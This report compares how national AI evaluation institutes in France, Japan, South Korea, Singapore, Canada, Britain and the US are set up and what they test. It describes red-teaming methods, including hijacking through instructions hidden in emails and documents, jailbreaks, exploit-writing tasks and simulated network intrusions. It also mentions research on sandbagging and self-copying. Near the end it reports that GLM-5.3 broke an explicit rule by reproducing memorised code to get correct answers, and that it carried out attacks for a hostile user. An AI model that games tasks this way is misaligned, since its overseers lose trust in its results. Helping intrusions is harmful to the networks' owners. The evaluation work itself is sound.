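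An institute without powers depends on its host much more than a regulator does. A regulator has to perform the duties listed in its statute, even if its staff would prefer other work. An institute without powers usually borrows its first employees from the host, and they bring the test methods they already know. The host also controls the institute's money. The institute can't demand information, so it has to get it from people who already talk to the host.

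If a chatbot explains how to grow a pathogen, a defence secretariat will want to know whether a terrorist could use the answer, and may classify the result. A measurement laboratory will check whether two testers get the same score. University researchers will probably try to find out why the model failed to refuse, and publish a paper.

| Country | Name of the institute at its launch | Host or lead body | Legal basis | Cybersecurity body |
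|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) | Defence and national security secretariat, with the enterprise directorate | Government decision | ANSSI, which is a member |
| Japan | AI Sēfuti Insutityūto | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Prime minister's instruction | Cabinet cybersecurity office, which takes part |
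| South Korea | Ingongjineung Anjeon Yeonguso | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision, then the AI Basic Act | National Intelligence Service for government, KISA for companies |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Cyber Security Agency |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute; Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | Industry department | Government programme | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |

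### France's partnership under a defence secretariat

France launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Britain put "security" into its institute's name. LNE (2025), the national measurement laboratory and a member of INESIA, translated the name as "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security", although *sécurité* can also mean "safety".

INESIA is a partnership with no legal existence of its own. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the AI programme at the computer science institute Inria, explained in the institute's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that the government had created no new entity. INESIA therefore can't employ anyone, sign a contract with an AI company or impose a fine. Its members have to do these things, if they have the power.

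Two government bodies lead it. The Secrétariat général de la défense et de la sécurité nationale (SGDSN) works for the prime minister and prepares the meetings of the president's defence council. The Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), in the economy ministry, promotes French business. Four members do the technical work:

| Member | What it did before INESIA | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
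| ANSSI | Protected the state and essential services from cyberattacks | Tests of models' hacking abilities |
| Inria | Public research in computer science | The research programme |
| LNE | Measured the performance of products, including AI | Evaluation of reliability and performance |
| PEReN | Analysed digital platforms for French regulators | Data science and support for regulation |

Le Voyer said these bodies had already been working together on AI evaluation for more than a year, and they had results to show less than two weeks after the launch. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) announced the results of the agency's recent work with French and foreign partners on AI and cybersecurity, which it had presented at that month's AI summit in Paris.

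The members described the new institute's purpose differently. LNE listed three missions, starting with the evaluation of models' reliability and performance, and mentioned its own record of more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years. Le Voyer's list started with a research programme led by Inria. He also stressed that INESIA would deal with more than security. It would develop metrics and test protocols for all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, from robustness to transparency, and would study ordinary AI systems as well as the most advanced ones. One early project was a public ranking of language models by their French, based on questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam.

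The prime minister also saw a broad purpose for INESIA. In the government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), he presented it as a way to create trust in AI, in a passage that also covered schools, trade unions and "AI cafés" where the public could discuss the technology.

By the end of 2026 the defence side was more visible. INESIA held a public day on AI evaluation and *sécurité* on 7 December, and ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four areas of work:

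- **Cybersecurity:** how much a model can contribute to an attack on a computer system.
- **AI agents:** ANSSI describes this area in exactly the same words as the first, perhaps by mistake.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** what sensitive knowledge a model gives away.
- **Information manipulation:** where models stand on the competing narratives in public debates.

ANSSI writes that all this work is meant to adapt the state's response to the risks AI poses to national security. Three of the four areas match jobs the SGDSN already had. An organisation chart in the SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* shows that the secretariat includes ANSSI, with 696 staff, and VIGINUM, a 56-person service that detects foreign digital interference. The secretariat also coordinates France's plans for chemical and biological attacks. The four areas do not include discrimination, which does not obviously fall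 within a defence secretariat's remit.

This is the best evidence from the five countries that a host shapes an institute's work, but it comes from the cybersecurity agency's account of an event about national security. INESIA's members also do other work. ANSSI mentions support for applying the AI Act, and in September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the *sécurité* and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The programme looks like the one Le Voyer had promised for INESIA, although LaLIST presents it as part of Inria's own mission to run national research programmes on digital technology. A researcher it funds could spend years on the reliability of medical AI without dealing with the SGDSN.

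INESIA's members can also work on privacy outside the institute. On the same day as the event, France's data protection authority, CNIL, which is not a member of INESIA, published a free tool with three of the institute's four members, Inria, ANSSI and PEReN. The tool attacks a model to check whether it has retained personal data (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). France thus used security methods on a social harm and left the subject with the regulator already responsible for personal data.

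ANSSI's dual position makes it hard to say where the agency's work ends and the institute's begins. *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, published by ANSSI, divides the agency's interest in AI into the cybersecurity *of* AI (protecting AI systems from attack), cybersecurity *through* AI (using AI for defence) and cybersecurity *in the face of* AI (coping with attackers who use it). INESIA's cyber tests mostly belong to the third category. ANSSI has published advice on protecting generative AI systems under its own name, as well as an opinion in early December 2026 on what AI's recent mathematical results meant for cryptography. But the technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity, released at the INESIA event, carries the names of ANSSI, Inria and PEReN.

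ANSSI's strategic plan for 2025–2027 lists regulation among the agency's five missions, alongside defence, knowledge, sharing and support. An ANSSI engineer testing a company's model for INESIA may therefore have no authority over the company, yet work for an agency that can supervise its networks. Much of that supervision still depends on parliament passing a cybersecurity law on which companies' new obligations depend. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, noted in October that the National Assembly had not yet debated the law in full session, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

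Loupia's main subject was a defence council that President Macron had devoted entirely to AI the day before. The SGDSN prepares those councils, which gives INESIA's findings a short route to the president. The DGE also gives INESIA a route to industry, and France has economic reasons to use both. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models and trying to gain influence through AI *sécurité* instead. For 2027, INESIA plans to improve evaluation methods, develop a "sovereign" French ability to attack models in tests, and follow up on the diagnosis of incidents. None of these plans gives it a right of access to a model.

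### Japan's IT promotion agency

Japan set up its institute in February 2024, two months after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked for one at a meeting of the government's AI strategy council. The Cabinet Office gives it three tasks: studying standards for safety evaluations, studying how to carry them out, and working with similar institutes abroad. Officials did not have to choose between *anzen* (safety) and *sekyuriti* (computer security) because the institute's name borrows the English word "safety".

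Japan's AI Safety Institute sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). The IPA sets national exams for IT engineers and has also received reports of software vulnerabilities since 2004, so the institute works next to people who know how to handle security flaws. According to an overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), the secretariat is under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations participate.

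The Cabinet Office's list of participants includes the health, agriculture and transport ministries as well as the National Security Secretariat, the defence ministry, the police and the national cybersecurity centre, whose work a new cabinet office took over in 2025. With so many involved, no single ministry can easily run the institute for its own purposes. But the participants also have to agree on what it does, and they can agree more easily on a method for evaluating AI than on a verdict about a particular company's model.

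The Japan AI Safety Institute's output fits its host. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) covers evaluation methods and guides, international standards, conformity assessment and cooperation with other countries. An earlier task list (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025) includes disinformation countermeasures and "AI and cybersecurity" under safety standards, so the institute uses "safety" broadly. The institute studies how attacks affect AI, while the cabinet's cybersecurity office coordinates the national response to attacks.

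Under Japan's AI law of 2025, developers can still legally decline the institute's tests. The law promotes AI research and use and lets the government investigate harm and give advice, but it contains no penalties for companies that ignore the advice.

Money has limited the institute more than its mandate has. The Cabinet Office describes the institute's budget and staff as overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reports that the government drafted a plan in December 2025 to double the staff. The institute has kept its name and host, and the OECD's entry *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), from 30 July, still places it in the IPA. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, was also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo, which may have helped because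 the institute depends on companies' goodwill.

### South Korea's research institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory known for developing mobile phone technology and technical standards. The new institute's Korean name uses *anjeon* (safety), although its first director, Kim Myung-joo, came from a university department of information security.

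ETRI also had an affiliated National Security Research Institute, which develops technology to protect government communications. Its Korean name includes *boan* (security). ETRI therefore contained a safety institute and a security institute with separate jobs. Korean vocabulary fits this arrangement, but it can't have caused the choice of host, since ETRI could have housed both institutes under any names.

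The Korean institute is the only one of the five with a basis in an act of parliament. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. Article 12 defines AI safety as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property are protected from risks related to AI and the basis for trust in an AI society is maintained. This definition does not exclude intentional harm. The institute's tasks include analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and standards, and helping companies meet their safety duties.

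Those duties are in Article 32. They apply to AI systems whose training used more computation than a threshold set by decree, which is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the EU's figure. The company has to:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life
2. set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to AI-related safety incidents
3. submit the results to the science minister.

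The minister can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is unlikely to deter a company that can afford to train a model of this size, but an order to stop could cost it far more.

In South Korea, the minister holds formal power over AI safety and the institute supplies expertise. Some people want a similar arrangement for Britain, with testers advising a separate enforcer. One advantage over Britain's voluntary system is that the Korean minister can ask for a company's risk assessment without negotiating first. The law doesn't give the institute itself a right to test unreleased models.

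The phrase for "safety incidents" is *anjeon sago*, which in everyday Korean means an accident. A chatbot's dangerous medical advice fits that description much better than the theft of a model's weights, although theft could lead to the harms in Article 12. In practice, other bodies would handle the theft. The National Intelligence Service is responsible for cybersecurity in government, and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) helps private companies after an attack. KISA and ETRI both answer to the science ministry, so the minister can settle many disputes over who should handle a case. The Act also excludes AI used only for defence or national security.

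### Singapore's university centre

Of the five countries, Singapore had the least to set up. In May 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which already had a building and a director, as the country's AI Safety Institute. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million of public money for research on "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse data without exposing personal information.

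The institute's name is in English, the government's working language. Malay and Mandarin, also official languages, each have one everyday word for both safety and security, but this seems to have made no difference to the institute. Its research covers model testing, safer model design, content authenticity and governance. These subjects suit academics who had worked on digital trust, and they include unintended failures as well as deliberate fakes.

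A university can attract researchers who would not work for a ministry and publish most of what they find. It has less access to secrets about weapons and no authority over companies. If its researchers found a serious flaw in a bank's chatbot, they would have to rely on the bank's regulator to act on it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both regulates and promotes the digital industry, connects Singapore's institute to government policy and runs the country's voluntary testing programme for AI.

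The Cyber Security Agency has a stronger legal position, because the Cybersecurity Act of 2018 lets its head give binding directions to operators of essential computer systems. It published guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, five months after the institute's designation. Protecting AI from attackers stayed with the agency, while research on how models behave went to the university. This division is close to the engineers' distinction between security and safety, although a single AI system, such as one in a power station, could need both kinds of help at once.

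### One Canadian institute with two names

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years. Its English name is the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, and its French name is the Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle. English and French have equal status in the federal government, so the two names are equally authoritative.

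The English and French names belong to one body with one budget, staff and programme, so any difference in meaning between "safety" and "sécurité" can't have produced a difference in the work. French-speaking readers may expect more about hackers, but the research is the same under both names.

The French and Canadian institutes both have *sécurité* in their French names, but France put a defence secretariat in joint charge of its institute, while Canada put its industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, in charge. The department works through two research organisations. CIFAR, a charity that funds international research networks, runs a programme for independent scientists, and the National Research Council, the government's main research agency, carries out projects on government priorities.

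CIFAR's programme has supported work on bias against dialects, protecting courts from fabricated evidence, and technical research on making models safe. Its scientists can propose subjects that a defence official would probably not have chosen. The four areas that INESIA presented in December 2026 look very different, although both institutes have "sécurité" in their French names. Two countries are too few to prove that the host body caused the difference, and Canada also had a strong academic AI community that wanted such a programme.

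Canada's institute has no powers of its own. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order companies to deal with risks from high-impact AI, but it died when parliament's session ended in January 2025, less than two months after the institute's launch. An industry department has good reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, and without the bill it had few other ways to influence them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, advises on attacks against AI systems and helps organisations that suffer them.

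Seven months after Canada launched its institute, CAISI, the United States gave its own institute the same initials. For more than a year, readers had to check which government's institute "CAISI" referred to.

### A network without "safety" in its name

All five countries belong to an international network of AI institutes, together with Australia, Kenya, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Most of the ten members agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the ten first met that November in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

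The old name no longer described all the members. Britain and the United States had dropped "Safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year, and France's institute had never used the word in English. The European Union takes part through its AI Office, a regulator. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada had kept the word, but a name that fitted only them would have left out Britain and the United States, the two members with the most experience testing frontier models.

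American politics probably mattered as well. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. American officials whose mandate included resisting foreign regulation would have struggled to promote a network whose name suggested common safety rules. "Measurement" was easier to support because it does not commit anyone to a rule.

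The new words also suited the work some of the hosts already did. NIST has done measurement work for American industry since 1901, and LNE does similar work for France. INESIA already had "evaluation" in its name, ahead of *sécurité*. Members that disagree about which harms a government should prevent can still agree on how to repeat a test in another language and get a comparable result.

Small institutes have gained the most from this. Japan led the network's work on joint testing despite its modest budget, and the smaller members can adopt methods that the much larger British institute has already tried. The United States has stayed in the network while renaming its institute twice. If the members had insisted on the word "safety", they might have kept a clearer purpose but lost the US government, which has the closest access to most frontier developers.

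When the network replaced "safety" with "measurement" in its name, its members gave up a standard by which outsiders could judge them, namely whether they had made AI safer. A network for measurement can do its job perfectly even if it finds that every model is dangerous, because it can leave the response to governments. The term "advanced AI" also narrows the subject. It fits the work on hacking and pathogens, but it leaves little room for the recruitment programs and credit scores that INESIA was supposed to help regulate under the AI Act.

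Officials still sometimes use the old name. In December 2026, ANSSI listed closer technical cooperation with "les AISI" among INESIA's aims for 2027. The abbreviation stands for "AI safety institutes", but ANSSI explained it to French readers as the international network of AI *evaluation* institutes.

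## Which risks each institution tests

The members of the measurement network have different names, hosts and mandates, but most of their published results measure how well AI models can hack. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking skills of one Chinese model, and in October Japan's institute published a test of another. Britain's institute had "security" in its name, Japan's had "safety", and the American one had neither word at the time.

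### Published tests compared with mandates

The table compares the risks that nine institutions are supposed to address with the risks they have visibly tested. It uses sources up to early December 2026. For the United States, Britain and Japan, these are mandates, guides and published evaluations. For the other six, they are laws, standards, work programmes and official accounts, so the table may miss tests that these six published elsewhere. It leaves out the network's joint exercises.

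"Tested" means completed tests are public. "Named" means the documents include the risk but show no completed test. "Absent" means they leave the risk out, and "unclear" means they are too general to tell.

| Institution | Malfunction | Misuse | Loss of control | Attacks on the AI system | Social harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI, formerly CAISI | Absent | Tested (hacking, biology) | Named, for foreign systems | Tested (hijacking, jailbreaks) | Tested (Chinese censorship); bias absent |
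| UK: AI Security Institute | Absent | Tested (hacking, biology, chemistry) | Tested (self-copying, hidden abilities) | Tested (jailbreaks) | Tested (persuasion); bias absent |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Named | Tested (hacking) | Absent | Named | Named |
| EU: AI Office | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| China: CAC and TC260 | Tested, by companies | Named | Named | Named | Tested, by companies |
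| France: INESIA | Named | Named | Unclear | Named | Named |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Named | Named | Unclear | Unclear | Named |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Named | Named | Unclear | Unclear | Named |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Named | Named | Unclear | Unclear | Named |

Misuse is the only risk for which the American, British and Japanese institutes have all published their own results. None of them publishes regular tests for malfunctions, although ordinary users are much more likely to get an invented fact than instructions for making a weapon. CAISI counts wrong answers in mathematics and programming, but it treats them as a sign of low ability. China's filing standard comes closer to a routine check of ordinary answers, though it mostly covers harmful content.

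An institution may have run tests that the table doesn't show, because some work isn't public. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, and it gives some findings only to developers and governments. The NSA's benchmark for hacking skills is classified. An institute also doesn't necessarily do everything in its mandate. CAISI's tasks included looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, but its long assessment of a Chinese model in July 2026 contained no test for either.

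### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In NIST's list of the American institute's publications, the assessments of individual models since June 2025 all concern Chinese developers, with American models included for comparison. The Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in hacking, programming, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

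pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts abilities into points, and every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90% of the time.

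CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public, so developers had less opportunity to train on the answers. CAISI also compared prices and found DeepSeek cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks. Only one of the nine benchmarks concerned hacking, and none tested safeguards. The assessment is therefore more useful for judging China's progress than how dangerous the model is.

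CAISI examined GLM-5.2 more broadly. The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had released this model in June 2026. These are the main results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Subject | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Set tasks in software, science and mathematics | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Writing attack code | Gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 21.4% of possible points, against 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview |
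| Hijacking | Hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model handled as an office assistant | None of 31 public attacks worked |
| Openly malicious hacking requests | Made 30 requests, alone and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Attack code with no stated bad purpose | Set 10 of the V8 tasks and watched for refusals | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology | Asked questions from a private list | Answered more often, and in more detail, than American models |

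GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it wrote attack code when this was simply set as a task. Criminals have no reason to state their intentions, so the 10 tasks are a better guide to the real danger than the 30 requests. The jailbreaks mostly backfired, because the best ones tended to make the model's answers to hacking questions less detailed.

CAISI also used an automated system that keeps generating new hijacking attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed-weight ones. The biology test measures whether the model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct, so a detailed recipe that would fail in the laboratory counts against the model as much as one that would work.

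These safeguard results probably understate the danger, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. On 17 September, CAISI found that it was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks (quoted in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The model scored about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%, on CAISI's V8 tasks, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, so the score is higher than an average would be.

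Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so this comparison needs independent confirmation, but CAISI had already found that the previous version of GLM would write attack code.

An earlier American evaluation tested political content. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed censorship and poor security as possible risks to application developers, consumers and national security. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did not include a political test.

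China's filing standard also tests political answers, but its criteria for a good answer are nearly the opposite. If a chatbot repeated the Party's position on Taiwan, that answer could help its developer pass the Chinese test but count as evidence of censorship in the American one. Both governments could call the result a matter of national security.

### Britain's wider range of subjects

The British institute has published results on more kinds of risk than CAISI has. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and "human influence".

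The institute tests hacking with short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The lowest suits someone with technical training but little knowledge of hacking, such as a data analyst, and the highest normally takes a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The institute also builds simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations.

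UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on 70 of the short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025, UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper. A long run in the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a short task, but asking again usually worked. The testers warned that they had not tried hard to get the best out of the open models, so the real performance gap could be smaller.

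The AI Security Institute first gave its biology and chemistry questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. It reports that by late 2025, frontier models had far surpassed this level in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. Answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory, so the institute also tests whether models can write experimental procedures and find out why an experiment failed.

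In October 2026 the AI Security Institute turned to specialised biological models, which the American threshold for hacking skills doesn't cover. In one study, removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models reduced their dangerous abilities without much effect on others, but further training might restore the dangerous ones. Another study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild a biological tool from the paper that described it. If they can, restricting access to the original tool will provide less protection.

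The institute has found that developers' safeguards are improving but remain uneven. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, protection varies substantially between developers and between types of misuse. A user who can't get help with a pathogen from one company's chatbot may therefore get it from another's, or get help with a different crime from the same chatbot.

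The tests of autonomy come closest to measuring the risk of loss of control. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that models succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. These figures are a year old and understate what current models can do. The institute also tests models on simplified versions of AI research and of self-copying, in which a model would have to set itself up on other computers.

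Researchers also look for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. This matters for misuse too, because a low score on a hacking or biology test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. An institute concerned only with hostile users would still need some research on misbehaving models to know whether it could trust its results.

The largest study was the AI Security Institute's work on persuasion, published in *Science*, which had more than 76,000 participants. The researchers found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The test of influence on voters therefore also revealed a malfunction, because a company could make its chatbot less truthful just by training it to be more convincing.

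### The British and American test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested a model together in 2024, when both were called safety institutes. In July 2026 they tested another, Kimi K3, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it but before anyone could download its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines the V8 tasks with a British simulation called The Last Ones.

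The simulation is a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

On the V8 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

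UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. A real network would be harder to attack than the simulation, which has no human defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers intended an attacker to find. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the institutes could run.

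### Japan's broad guide and narrower test

Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024. The guide has ten headings: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk and unintended uses, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. These cover malfunctions, misuse, attacks and social harms, but loss of control has no separate heading. Companies can use the guide to plan their own tests, and it sets no pass mark.

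The institute's own tests in autumn 2026 were much narrower. On 2 October it reported that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. Its staff then ran the same V8 benchmark on GLM-5.3, which at first scored 0.61 out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

According to 日本時事新聞, the testers checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the model received its earlier reasoning and whether it used its reasoning mode. They then reran both Chinese models, and GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 while GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. The testers could not tell how much each change had contributed.

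The scores from different institutes are close enough to be useful but too far apart to treat as exact:

| Model | Japan's institute | CAISI, alone or with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5%, then 21.0% with new settings | 21.4%, then 24% in the joint report |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.8%, then 52.1% with new settings | About 61%, best of three attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6% | 38.1% |

If Japan's testers had published the first result without checking it, companies might have concluded that GLM-5.3 posed little danger. The second result doesn't prove that the model can break into a real browser, which has other layers of protection around V8. The flaws were also already public, so the model's training data may have included solutions.

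The Japanese institute's advice also fits the work of the IPA, which handles reports of software flaws. The institute proposed that companies use AI test results to help decide which flaws to repair first. A company would check which flaw the model had exploited, whether the company used the affected software, and whether outsiders could reach that software.

### Joint tests in several languages

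The international network has tested subjects that its largest members rarely cover in their own publications. In 2025 its members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and an AI model judged the answers.

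The models' safeguards varied between languages and were often somewhat weaker outside English. The AI judge made mistakes that the human reviewers had to catch. In a later exercise, the members tested agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. NIST reports that the network has also published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement.

A safeguard that fails in Telugu can lead to both accidents and attacks. A Telugu speaker may get dangerous advice without trying to, and an attacker who speaks only English can translate a forbidden request into Telugu and translate the answer back. A tester worried about accidents would give most weight to languages with many users, while one worried about attackers would look for the language in which safeguards are weakest, however few people speak it.

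### How the framing enters a test

Testers first have to decide what kind of user to test for. Under China's filing standard, testers assume ordinary users and check a large sample of answers. CAISI's 30 hacking requests simulate a self-declared criminal, while its V8 tasks simulate a skilled person who gives the model a flaw and a working environment. The British simulation starts with an intruder already inside the network. GLM-5.2 looks fairly safe on CAISI's hacking requests but unsafe on its V8 tasks.

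They also need a point at which a result becomes worrying. UK AISI compares models' biology scores with those of human experts, which at least relates to what a malicious novice could gain. CAISI's "months behind" figure compares China's AI industry with America's, but a model eight months behind could still be dangerous. UK AISI uses almost the same measure to estimate how long defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

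How testers count successes can change the result as much as the tasks do. Suppose a model completes an attack in a share p of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten tries are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but the calculation shows why a security agency would worry about a model that usually fails. A company considering the same model as an assistant would care more about its average performance, because it needs the model to work nearly every time.

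American testers are moving towards a more direct measure of misuse. In November 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using a model. A typical uplift study gives some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, then compares their results. Such a study would correct the weakness in CAISI's biology test, because wrong instructions don't help anyone make a pathogen. But it needs many volunteers and safe substitutes for dangerous tasks, so it is much slower than asking a model questions.

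Institutions also choose how much of their tests to keep secret. CAISI keeps its hijacking test private and describes its biology questions in only two sentences. The arguments for a classified hacking benchmark also apply to these tests, but nobody outside CAISI can check whether the questions are realistic. The V8 tasks are public, so Japan's institute could repeat CAISI's work and notice when its own settings were wrong.

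### GLM-5.3 with a hostile user and with an ordinary task

Irregular, a private company that tests AI for security risks, ran both kinds of test on GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the results.

In the first test, Irregular assumed a hostile user and asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 attacks on simulated networks, each with several interdependent steps. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once. It moved from one machine to another, wrote and repaired its own tools, and extracted the target data. Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model.

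In the second case, the user's request was legitimate. The model had to find flaws that the testers had put into open-source programs, which is ordinary work for a company's security staff. The instructions forbade it to reproduce code from memory, because it could then find the flaws by comparing the altered program with the original. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code anyway, though nobody had tried to trick it into doing so, and got correct answers that way.

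| | Attacks on simulated networks | Search for planted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| User's aim | To break in | To find flaws in a program |
| What the model did | Followed instructions and completed 3 of 13 attacks | Broke an explicit rule to reach correct answers |
| What went wrong | It helped a hostile user | It disobeyed a legitimate user |
| Useful response | Repair likely targets, watch for attacks | Limit the model's access, check how it reaches its answers |

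An agency responsible only for hostile users would record the first result but might ignore the second, because nobody was attacked. A body responsible only for unintended behaviour could do the reverse. Fixing one problem would not fix the other. If Z.ai taught the model to refuse every attack, the model might still break rules while doing permitted work, and teaching it to follow every rule exactly would make it a more reliable tool for criminals.

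The second problem also makes some measurements of hacking skill less reliable. In related tests that did not forbid the use of remembered code, such code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful searches the testers examined. In some of these, it only supported a finding the model had already made, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the successes were false. But a model that remembers the original program may seem better at finding new flaws than it is.

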